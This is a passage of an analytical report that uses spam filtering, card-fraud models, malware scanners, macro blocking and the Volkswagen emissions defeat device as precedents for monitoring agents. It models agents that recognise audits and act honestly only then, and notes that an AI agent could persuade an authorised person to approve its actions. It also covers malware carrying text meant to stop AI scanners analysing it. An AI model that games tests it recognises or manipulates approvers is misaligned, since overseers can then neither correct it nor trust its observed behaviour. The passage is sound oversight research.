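Email was designed without a reliable way to check the sender's address. Three later standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let the owner of a domain, such as example.com, list the servers allowed to send its mail, sign its messages cryptographically, and tell receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks. Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo Mail have required bulk senders to use all three. Gmail applies the rule to anyone who sends its users about 5,000 or more messages a day, and expects them to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for its consumer email service in May 2025.

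Gmail counted 65% fewer unauthenticated messages sent to its users in 2024. Spam may have fallen by less, because some of the decrease may have come from honest companies that set up authentication to comply, and spammers can authenticate mail from domains they have just registered. The main benefit is that spammers can no longer exploit another company's reputation as easily. When users report their messages, the reports count against the spammers' own domains, and they have to start again with new ones that nobody trusts yet.

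### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Outsiders cannot easily check such a figure, because only the provider sees everything it rejects, and it also decides what counts as spam. Independent measurements are narrow. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to the Storm botnet's mailing lists and found that about one in 15,000 pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox. None reached a Hotmail inbox, while a commercial filter at their university let through about one in 760. They cautioned that one campaign over a short period is not enough to rank the services.

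Language models now write much of the spam that filters catch. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the security company Barracuda, estimated that by April 2025 models had written about 51% of the spam in their data and about 14% of the messages that impersonate a colleague or business partner to obtain money. Both figures depend on a detector of AI-written text, and the total variation distance between human and AI text limits how accurate any such detector can be. The data included only messages that Barracuda's systems had already flagged, so the figures do not measure whether AI-written spam gets through more often.

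A spam filter does not have to determine whether a person or a model wrote a message, since plenty of legitimate mail is AI-written too. Language models let spammers avoid clues such as poor grammar and easily vary every message. But spammers were already varying every message automatically in 2008, and better text does not improve the sending server's reputation or change where the links lead.

### Who has the advantage

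The operator of a large spam filter usually has far more data and computing power than any one spammer. It sees mail from many senders and reports from many users, while a spammer sees little beyond his own messages. The operator can also limit what the spammer learns. In 2008 Gmail accepted much of the Storm botnet's spam sent to it and moved it to the junk folder later, so the botnet recorded a success even though few people would read the message. Hotmail rejected most Storm spam at the server, so the botnet recorded a failure.

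Even with these advantages, filters have not ended spam, because sending is so cheap that a few sales per hundred million messages can make it profitable. The history of spam shows that a strong monitor can contain less capable defectors for decades, but it gives little reason to expect a weak monitor to contain a more capable agent. Payment pressure is the more relevant precedent for a weak monitor, because a test buyer needed no special skill to find out which bank a seller used.

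## Payment fraud models

Banks, which can cut off a spammer's income, also have to find fraud among the payments they process. A spam filter can put a doubtful message in the junk folder, where the user may still find it, but a bank has to decide whether to approve a card payment while the customer waits. It may not find out for weeks whether it was right.

### From purchase to dispute

When someone pays by card, the shop's payment company sends the details to the bank that issued the card. The bank's fraud model turns them into features, such as the amount, the country, and the number of payments made with the card in the past hour. From these it calculates a risk score, which ideally equals the probability that the payment is fraudulent. The bank approves payments with low scores. It declines those above a threshold or asks for an extra check, such as a one-time passcode sent to the customer's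 phone. If the bank approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder may notice the charge and dispute it. The dispute gives the bank a label, a record of whether the payment was fraudulent, which it can use to train its next model.

The threshold follows from the cost of each mistake. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank 100 and a wrongly refused payment costs it 5. If the probability of fraud is *p*, approving the payment costs 100*p* on average and declining it costs 5(1 − *p*). Declining is cheaper when

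$$100p>5(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{5}{105}\approx4.8\%.$$

Of the payments right at this threshold, 20 out of 21 are honest. Because fraud is rare, a payment still needs strong evidence against it to reach the threshold. In a sample of card payments described in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), 0.173% were fraudulent. For a payment in that sample to reach a 4.8% probability of fraud, its features would have to be about 29 times as common among frauds as among honest payments.

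If a missed fraud costs *L* and a wrong refusal costs *c*, a bank should refuse a payment when the probability of fraud is above *c*/(*c* + *L*), so the threshold should be lower for larger payments. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts the average fraudulent payment in Europe in 2024 at €76 by card and €2,155 by bank transfer. A bank that bears the whole loss and loses €5 by a wrong refusal should refuse the card payment if the probability of fraud is above 6.2%, and the transfer if it is above 0.23%.

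Suppose the bank can also run an extra check, which costs 1 in inconvenience when the customer is honest and stops 90% of frauds. Its average cost is then (1 − *p*) + 10*p*. With the original costs of 100 and 5, the bank should approve payments whose probability of fraud is below about 1.1%, check those between 1.1% and 29%, and decline the rest. It therefore checks many payments that it would otherwise have declined.

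### Why the models go stale

Fraud labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that, in a real card system, the bank blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, and about 78% of the accounts had at least two further transactions the same day. Frauds also come in bursts. In a sample with a 0.173% fraud rate, 37.5% of consecutive frauds were at most 60 seconds apart.

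The labels are also incomplete. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that investigators have time to check only a few alerts, and that the bank learns about other frauds only if customers report them. Some customers rarely read their statements, so the bank records some frauds as honest payments. Payments that the bank refuses never lead to a dispute, so it is hard to find out whether refusing them was right. The bank could find out for a few suspicious payments by approving them at random. But with the costs above, approving a payment with a 20% chance of fraud costs 20 on average and refusing it costs 4, so each such label costs 16.

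Dal Pozzolo and colleagues showed in 2015 that card-fraud models have to adapt to new patterns while most labels are still missing. One method from this line of research updates the model daily, using investigators' verdicts and older payments whose labels have since arrived. The verdicts are recent but cover only payments that already looked suspicious. The delayed labels also cover ordinary payments, but they reflect older fraud patterns.

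Fraudsters find out within seconds whether a payment went through. The EBA and ECB suggest that some of them test large volumes of card numbers and look for purchases that do not require strong authentication. A fraudster with thousands of stolen numbers can learn from refusals about as easily as a spammer learns from blocked messages.

In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tried to shorten the bank's side of this loop, using payment data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange where two of them work. One language model scored each payment using recent activity. A second studied past errors once their labels had arrived and proposed new rules, which a separate program accepted only if the data supported them. The system did better on every detection measure than the same scoring model without updates, and it detected an emerging burst of fraud. It also scored higher than conventional models,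 including a periodically retrained one, but the researchers describe those gains only as higher point estimates, so it is unclear how much was due to chance.

Watching for changes in the payments themselves does not require labels, but it is a poor substitute for them. If 0.173% of payments are fraudulent and every fraudster changes methods completely, the distribution of all payments shifts by at most 0.00173 in total variation distance, which ordinary changes in shopping could easily hide. Another approach is to estimate a model's accuracy from its own scores, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates typically become too optimistic when fraud patterns change, because the scores no longer match the true probabilities.

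### Chip cards and displacement

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds fixed data that a criminal can copy onto a fake card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so copying the data from one payment is not enough to make another. The chip does not protect online purchases where the buyer only types in the card details.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, attributes the decline in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to the use of chips in British payment cards and their later adoption abroad.

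| UK-issued cards | 2016 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card losses | £36.9m | £16.3m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchase losses | £432.3m | £506.4m | £423.5m |
| Remote purchase cases | 1.44m | 2.05m | 3.20m |

Remote purchases accounted for 71% of card fraud losses in 2025. The number of cases more than doubled in nine years, but the total loss hardly changed because the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and similar checks with this reduction, though criminals now trick customers into revealing the codes.

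The United States introduced chip cards on a large scale in 2015. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, a report on debit cards in 2023, describes the result as a shift from in-person to remote fraud. But in 2026, Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found in the Board's data that the rate of counterfeit debit card fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard did not fall between 2015 and 2021. It then fell by 0.9 basis points, to 8.0, by 2023 (one basis point is $1 per $10,000 spent). Remote fraud rates rose gradually from 2011 to 2021, so chips probably explain only part of the increase.

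Hayashi puts in-person card fraud at 0.7 basis points of in-person card spending in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), compared with 14.2 on US networks of the Visa and Mastercard type. Remote payments made up 28% of the value of European card payments in 2024 but 83% of the fraud. This would fit with fraud having moved from in-person to remote payments, although remote payments might have been riskier anyway.

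Fraud may also have moved across borders. European rules require strong customer authentication, meaning two independent proofs of identity, for many electronic payments. The EBA and ECB found that the card fraud rate was about 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where such proof may not be required, than for domestic payments.

### Tricking customers into paying

A criminal who cannot get past the bank's checks can persuade the customer to pass them for him. If the customer sends him the money by bank transfer, this is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud in the UK. UK losses from it rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025, while losses from unauthorised payments fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million. In the EEA, manipulation of the payer accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024.

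These payments are hard to detect because the real customer makes them, often from the usual device and with the right password. Much of what used to distinguish fraudulent payments from honest ones is gone, so the total variation distance between them shrinks. In romance scams, criminals build trust and usually ask for small amounts first, and the average British case involves 9.7 payments.

The tricks have also changed in response to new checks. A British bank can compare the recipient's name with the name on the account, which helps when a criminal poses as the customer's solicitor and supplies his own account number. Scams that redirect a payment in this way accounted for over half of losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. The name check does not help when the money goes to the person the customer meant to pay, for example for a fake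 investment. Losses from scams of this kind rose by 35% in 2025.

Passcodes also become less useful if customers often reveal them. If this reduces the share of frauds that the extra check stops from 90% to 50%, the bank should use the check only for payments with a fraud probability of 2.0–7.4%, instead of 1.1–29%. The bank then has to refuse more honest payments outright.

A bank needs information from outside the payment to detect these scams. UK Finance describes a scheme that gives banks real-time signals from mobile networks. From early 2027, Belgian banks plan to limit transfers to €5,000 and impose a four-hour wait before customers can raise the limit, to give them time to reconsider. An AI agent that could persuade an authorised person to approve its actions would create the same difficulty for a monitor that checks only for approval.

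### Fraud per unit of spending

Total losses tend to grow as people spend more, so the rate of fraud is a better measure of how well detection is working.

| Series | Earlier rate | Later rate | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-issued cards | 0.084% (2016) | 0.057% (2025) | Down by about a third |
| US debit and prepaid cards, large issuers | 0.078% (2011) | 0.176% (2023) | More than doubled, almost level since 2021 |
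| EEA-issued cards | 0.026% (first half of 2022) | 0.031% (second half of 2024) | Rose, then fell slightly |
| All EEA payments covered | about 0.002% (2022) | about 0.002% (2024) | Level |

(UK Finance prints its ratio without a unit. The table treats it as a percentage, which fits the size of British card spending.)

Fraud can rise without changing the reported fraud rate for all EEA payments. The value of fraud rose by 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion, but the rate stayed level at 0.002%, a rounded figure that could represent anything between 0.0015% and 0.0025%. Large transfers also dominate the total value of payments, so a substantial rise in card fraud would barely affect the overall rate.

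The British card fraud ratio has improved partly because it leaves out authorised push payment (APP) fraud, where losses are growing. UK Finance does not count attempts that caused no loss, and it records investment scams when they are confirmed, sometimes years after they began. The US series excludes credit cards and bank transfers and covers only issuers with more than $10 billion in assets. None of the series measures how many legitimate payments banks refused, so a bank could lower its fraud rate by declining more payments.

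### Who bears the loss

The 4.8% threshold applies when the bank bears the full loss of 100 from a missed fraud. If someone else bears part of that loss, the bank saves money by letting more fraud through.

| Share of the loss that the bank bears | Declines above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 28.3% (US debit card issuers, 2023) | 15% |
| 15% (European payment firms, transfers, 2024) | 25% |

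Fraudsters are often abroad or unable to repay what they took, so liability rules mostly divide the loss among banks, shops and customers. From October 2015, the main US card networks shifted liability for counterfeit fraud to whichever bank or shop had not adopted chip technology. This gave shops a reason to buy new terminals, but the counterfeit fraud rates Hayashi reports did not fall quickly.

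Issuers' share of US debit fraud losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023. Merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%, largely because they bear most of the loss from remote fraud and more shopping moved online. Cardholders' share rose from under 2% to 21.8%. With the costs in the example, the drop in issuers' share would have led an issuer to raise its threshold from 7.7% to 15%. It is unclear from the Federal Reserve Board's figures whether issuers did this, and they spent more per transaction on fraud prevention in 2023 than in 2011.

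Britain shifted more of the loss from victims to banks in October 2024. Payment firms must now reimburse most individuals, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 if they are tricked into making a domestic payment and claim within 13 months. The sending and receiving firms share the cost. The sending bank therefore has less incentive to prevent fraud than if it were fully liable, but the receiving bank has a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. The receiving bank can see how those accounts behave, while the sending bank mainly sees its own customer's activity.

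Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* summarises an evaluation commissioned by the British regulator. The evaluation found that authorised push payment (APP) losses on Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, fell by around 21%, or £73 million a year, after the reimbursement rule took effect. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* adds that firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most, as one would expect if liability changed their behaviour. One worry was moral hazard, the risk that customers who expect a refund would take less care. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) says the regulator reported, with some qualification, no evidence that this was significant.

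UK Finance nevertheless recorded a 19% rise in authorised push payment (APP) fraud losses in 2025. Both findings can be correct, because the evaluation estimated the policy's effect rather than the overall trend, and UK Finance's total includes payments abroad, larger businesses and other payment systems. Some criminals may also have moved to payments the rule does not cover, but the totals alone cannot show this.

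UK Finance argues that reimbursement is not stopping the fraud and that technology companies should share the cost, since 66% of APP cases begin online. Its members pay the refunds, so they have an interest in that conclusion, and the online cases account for only 32% of losses. But the cost formula supports part of the argument. For a platform that bears none of the loss from a fraudulent advert, *L* is zero and the threshold is 100%, so on cost alone it gains nothing by removing the advert, even when it is certain of the fraud.

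## Malware scanners

A malware scanner can examine an entire program before it runs, whereas a bank has to judge a payment from a few details. Even so, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no scanner can always tell correctly whether a program will do harm.

### Cohen's proof

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. His proof, which he had already set out in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), begins by supposing that a perfect scanner *D* exists. Somebody could then write a program *C* that runs *D* on *C* itself and acts against the answer:

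- if *D* answers "virus", *C* infects nothing, so it is not a virus;
- if *D* answers "not a virus", *C* infects other programs, so it is one.

*D* is wrong in both cases, so a perfect scanner cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for related tasks, such as detecting when a program unpacks hidden code and finding behaviour that occurs only after a trigger.

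A complete program contains enough information to determine whether it can infect others, so the total variation distance between viruses and other programs is 1. But no procedure can use that information to classify every program correctly.

The proof produces a program that a given scanner misjudges, but it does not show how often the scanner errs on programs people actually write. If *D* flags *C*, for example, it blocks a harmless program that hardly anyone would have an honest reason to write. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and misses to catch many viruses. He also observed that for any particular virus there is a scanner that can detect it, and for any particular scanner there is a virus that can evade it. Evans (2017) likewise argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the theory does not rule out solutions that work well in practice.

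The result holds no matter how skilled the scanner's makers are. Whoever writes *C* needs access to the scanner more than skill, which is one reason for makers to keep part of a scanner on their own servers.

### From signatures to learned classifiers

Early scanners searched files for signatures, which are sequences of bytes that occur in known malware. Cohen gave the example of a command that refused to run any program whose first line matched that of a known virus, which could be defeated by changing that line. Malware authors responded by varying the code from copy to copy, and by compressing or encrypting it so that the file looked different until it ran.

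Disguised code still has to run at some point, so security companies began running suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and recording what they did. Malware writers then produced code that waited before acting, or stayed inactive when its surroundings looked like a test.

Behavioural monitoring moved observation to the user's own computer, where malware must eventually act if its author is to gain anything. For instance, a monitor might stop a program that suddenly starts encrypting hundreds of documents. Malware authors responded by using functions that legitimate programs also use and by keeping suspicious activity infrequent. Cohen anticipated this in 1984, noting that a virus could stay below any threshold its author knew. He thought a low threshold might still be worthwhile, because a virus that has to stay below it spreads more slowly.

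Scanner makers also began to pool data from many machines, including how common a file is and which publisher's digital signature it carries. Malware writers had been giving each victim a different file, but this now made their files suspicious because each one was rare everywhere. They responded by making their programs appear to come from established publishers.

Learned classifiers trained on large collections of good and malicious files can recognise a new program that resembles known malware. Malware authors can change the features that a classifier measures, sometimes deliberately and sometimes as a side effect of other changes. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists new functions, disguise and adaptation to different environments as the main sources of drift.

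Modern products combine all these methods. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a malicious recipe-finding application. It carried a valid-looking signature, so the check of the file alone initially treated it as legitimate. It then drew suspicion because few programs in the affected organisations had the same signer and because the file's contents looked almost random, as compressed or encrypted code does. The attacker had hidden the code from one check in a way that made the file stand out to another. A sandbox test confirmed that the application was malicious. It reached more than 50 organisations, but Unit 42 reports that it never ran successfully on a protected machine.

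### Testing classifiers on later malware

By the late 2010s, researchers were publishing near-perfect scores for learned malware classifiers. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues suspected in *TESSERACT* (2018) that the tests were too easy. They collected 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and re-examined two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid.

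They measured performance by the F₁ score, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct flags}}{\text{all flags}+\text{all malicious apps}}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, a classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 8 good apps has an F1 score of 0.91. A classifier that catches 50 and wrongly flags 22 has an F1 score of 0.58.

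| How the researchers divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Good and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row matches how people use a classifier. In the random test, the researchers split the apps into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the training data almost always included relatives of the malware being tested, some of them newer than it. A classifier in use has to detect families that did not exist when its makers trained it.

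Collecting good and malicious apps from different periods causes another problem. Android gains new functions over time, so a classifier can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones.

An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can completely hide a scanner's drop in performance on apps newer than those it was trained on. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test apps, MaMaDroid had an F1 score of 0.96 even on later apps, but flagging every app would have scored 0.95. With 10% malware, which is closer to the estimates for Android, flagging every app scores only 0.18.

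Testing by date also changed which classifier looked best. A third system, based on deep learning, did about as well as DREBIN in the random test. It averaged 0.64 over the two later years, but DREBIN was better for the first few months. A company that retrains often might therefore choose a different classifier from one that rarely does.

Even these tests may overstate how well the classifiers work. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did, and left out apps flagged by one to three. Malware that every scanner missed would have counted as benign. The researchers also stopped at 2016 because scanners' verdicts take about a year to settle. Anyone who retrains a classifier on those verdicts would face the same delay.

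Retraining helps, but an extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

Researchers in 2026 largely assume the decay will happen and look for ways to manage it with fewer resources. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) looks for changes in the files themselves because, as with payments, the true labels needed to measure accuracy are generally unavailable. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes classifiers that withhold a verdict when their confidence is low, and others that are retrained on a mixture of typical and unusual older samples. Withholding a verdict avoids some mistakes, but then someone has to examine the file or decide whether to let it run.

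### Malware and language models

A malware author can use a language model to help write a program, or write one that queries a model while it runs. Investigators have found AI-written malware in real attacks. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a program, probably written by a model, that an extortion group used in early 2026 to keep its access to a server for more than a week. IBM called the program "relatively unspectacular". The main advantage of using a model to write malware seems to be speed. Unit 42 found seven versions of a partly AI-written ransomware program its makers had produced within six days.

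LameHug, which Russian state-backed hackers used in an espionage campaign against Ukraine, is the earliest known malware that queries an AI model. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported it in July 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*, the security firm CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication over traditional malware. CrowdStrike also counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, but that figure includes attackers who used AI for other purposes, such as writing phishing emails.

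In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that change their behaviour while running. In May 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that using AI to disguise code was still often experimental. Two programs that hackers had used against Ukrainian organisations contained harmless filler code, probably written by a model to hide the programs' purpose. One contained 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting, and analysts can use such repetition as a clue.

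Other malware that researchers have found may never have worked outside a laboratory. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes a Windows program that chooses its next action by a vote among four commercial language models. It doesn't need a server run by the attacker, so defenders lose something they usually look for and block. But the copy that Cisco Talos researchers examined had placeholder access keys, and they never saw it run against a real target. The companies that provide the models could also cancel a working copy's access.

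Unit 42 tried to measure how common such malware is. It collected 405 samples with some connection to AI, including programs that merely had "ChatGPT" in their name, and found only 12 of them on its customers' computers. Most of the rest were research code, security tests or ordinary malware with AI branding. Existing methods caught all 12, and Unit 42 did not describe any of them as consulting a model while running.

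These numbers come from a company that sells the protection, and its data from customers' computers ended in June 2025, a month before the report on LameHug. The search matched only exact copies of known files, so it would have missed malware that rewrites itself on each machine. The study is good evidence that AI-enabled malware was rare in early 2025, but weaker evidence about late 2026.

By then, attackers were also using AI agents for whole stages of break-ins. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that compared software before and after a security update, identified the weakness, and wrote and launched an attack without human help. In November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using another AI tool since at least August against targets including banks, governments and hospitals. Google found that the agents broke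 in by the same methods as before, relying on stolen passwords and outdated software. The tools worked faster than people but left traces that made them easier to catch. Google expects them to become stealthier as the models improve.

AI also gives defenders more to check. After fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP appeared in October 2026, people posted hundreds of AI-written attack programs that did not work. Security researchers had to test each one to find out whether it was dangerous, which took time away from real threats.

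Defenders have also begun to use language models. *Trident* combines them with records of program behaviour to improve malware detection, and Google uses the AI systems Big Sleep and CodeMender to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. Some malware authors have adapted to AI scanners by including text meant to stop a model from analysing the file. Talos traced one such trick to a security instructor and found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in an attack.

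### Blocking macros by default

Microsoft took a different approach to malicious macros. Macros are small programs that automate tasks in Word and Excel documents. For almost two decades, criminals commonly emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded recipients to enable them. Office used to show a warning with a button that did this. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office now blocks macros in files from the internet by default, and the warning no longer has that button.

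Apart from exceptions for trusted sources, this rule blocks malicious and harmless macros alike, so *t* and *f* are both close to 1 and *t* − *f* is close to 0. As a detector backed by a sanction, it would deter nobody. It works by reducing the gain *g*, because sending a macro achieves little if it will not run. The block depends only on whether the file contains a macro and where it came from, so even a very capable malware author gains nothing by making the macro look innocent. The rule also inconveniences honest users, since companies that exchange macros have to sign them, store them in trusted places or unblock them individually.

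*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the security company Proofpoint, found that email campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, campaigns using container files, such as archives and disk images, or Windows shortcut files rose from about 70 to nearly 200, Computer Weekly reported. Among these, campaigns using shortcut files rose from fewer than 10 to just over 70.

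Much of this displacement happened before most users had the new default. Microsoft announced restrictions on an older type of macro in October 2021 and on the main type in February 2022, but the block on the main type did not reach the standard version of Office until 27 July 2022. The advance notice gave companies time to adjust their own macros, but attackers apparently also began preparing as soon as they knew about the change.

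The block still seems to have made attackers' work harder. Proofpoint later found that they were trying one delivery method after another and had not settled on a reliable replacement. But Proofpoint counted campaigns, so its figures do not show whether fewer computers became infected. At the end of 2022, attackers turned to Microsoft's note-taking program, OneNote. Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2023* (2023) records a surge of OneNote campaigns in early 2023. Microsoft then announced plans to tighten security for files embedded in OneNote documents too.

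## Audits that can be predicted or recognised

Some malware stays inactive when it detects signs of a sandbox, so even the best detector finds no violation when examining it there. Any agent can do the same if it can tell an audit from ordinary use or knows when the audit will take place. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them.

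### How a car recognised its test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires carmakers to test new models in a laboratory before selling them. The car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds called a drive cycle. In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market, where much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) were about to take full effect. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people behind the project realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough customers would want. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the drive cycles. It ran the emission controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx that the standard allowed.

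In a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that cars with its larger engine used less of a NOx-reducing fluid when nobody was testing them. Using enough fluid all the time would have required a bigger tank, which would have left less luggage space and made the cars harder to sell.

The software was itself a detector, and it made errors. In 2012, parts began to fail in some cars. Engineers suspected that these cars had stayed in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they recognised a test. They also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

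Total variation distance also limits how well this kind of detector can work, but here it measures how far tests differ from ordinary use, and a smaller distance favours the monitor. Almost nobody drives a published speed sequence without turning the wheel, so the distance was close to 1.

Suppose a monitor tests an agent with probability *a*, in a trial separate from ordinary use. The agent recognises a share *r* of tests, behaves honestly in those, and violates the rest of the time. The detector flags him at rate *f* in the tests he recognises and at rate *t* in the others. His overall flag rate exceeds an honest agent's by only (1 − *r*)(*t* − *f*), so the deterrence condition becomes

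$$a(1-r)(t-f)F\ge g.$$

With *g* = 10, *F* = 100 and *t* − *f* = 0.80, the required test rate rises as follows.

| Share of tests recognised | Test rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 62.5% |
| 87.5% | 100% |
| above 87.5% | no rate is enough |

Volkswagen's software recognised practically every standard test, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

### What the road measurements showed

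For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars over five routes in California with portable measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, commissioned the work. Two of the cars were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). Both were also tested on the standard laboratory cycle, where the limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

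| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |

The researchers compared the same car in two settings, much as Xu's monitors compared two runs of the same request, so they did not need to know about the software. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less.

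The comparison still did not prove cheating. The third car met the standard on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly ones, so road emissions can be high for other reasons. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Volkswagen exploited this uncertainty for more than 18 months, as its employees gave regulators test results and technical explanations that pointed to innocent faults. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015.

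In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Two settlements in 2016, worth $14.7 billion and $1 billion, had dealt with the cars on the road and the environmental harm. Together the four amounts total $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each of roughly 590,000 cars.

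A sanction of that size should deter almost anyone who expects to be caught. If the software was worth $2,000 per car, for example, a 6% chance of losing $34,000 would have been enough to deter its use. Some lower-level engineers objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor approved it and told them, in effect, not to get caught. He may have underestimated both the sanction and the chance of detection.

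### Moving the test onto the road

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software. The 2017 settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the type of portable equipment that had revealed its cheating.

The European Union had begun preparing a road test before the scandal. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) dates the working group for the test to January 2011. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass tests on the road and in the laboratory. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) explains that road emissions may reach a set multiple of the laboratory limit, to allow for measurement error. The multiple was 2.1 at first, then 1.43, and 1.1 from September 2023. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, the road limit fell from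 168 to 88.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 117 cars on the road. All of the roughly 90 models approved under the new test met its road limits, while most older diesels emitted far more than their laboratory limits. The centre had helped develop the test, so it was partly evaluating its own work.

A road test also covers only some driving conditions. DieselNet's *EU* describes requirements for driving style and altitude gain that a trip must meet to be valid. A carmaker could let emissions rise outside those conditions without a valid test revealing it.

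Euro 7, the latest EU standard, goes further. It has applied to new types of car since 29 November 2026 and will generally apply to all new cars a year later, according to Libnanews' *Euro 7*. Origo's *Komoly felügyeletet kapnak az új autók, véget érhet az emissziós trükközés* (2026) reports that cars must now monitor their own emissions while driving and can pass the results to mechanics and authorities. If every trip is audited, a car designed to limit its emissions only during audits has to limit them on every trip. But the monitoring equipment is part of the car, so the authorities also have to check that nobody has tampered with it.

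### Twelve rounds of reports

Many regulators rely on figures that firms report about themselves, and a firm can misstate these figures only when nobody will check them. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a value between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds. The rounds represent six years of the half-yearly reports that EU law requires from very large online platforms. In the rounds it audits, the auditor compares the reported value with the true one.

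The researchers paired five ways of misreporting with five audit policies. The table gives the average number of rounds completed before the auditor flags the firm, counting a run without a flag as 12 rounds.

| What the firm does | One audit | Every third round | Four random rounds, announced | Every third round, with a minimum sample | Two audits, then every round after a suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
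| Always adds 0.05 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Reports the highest of five estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
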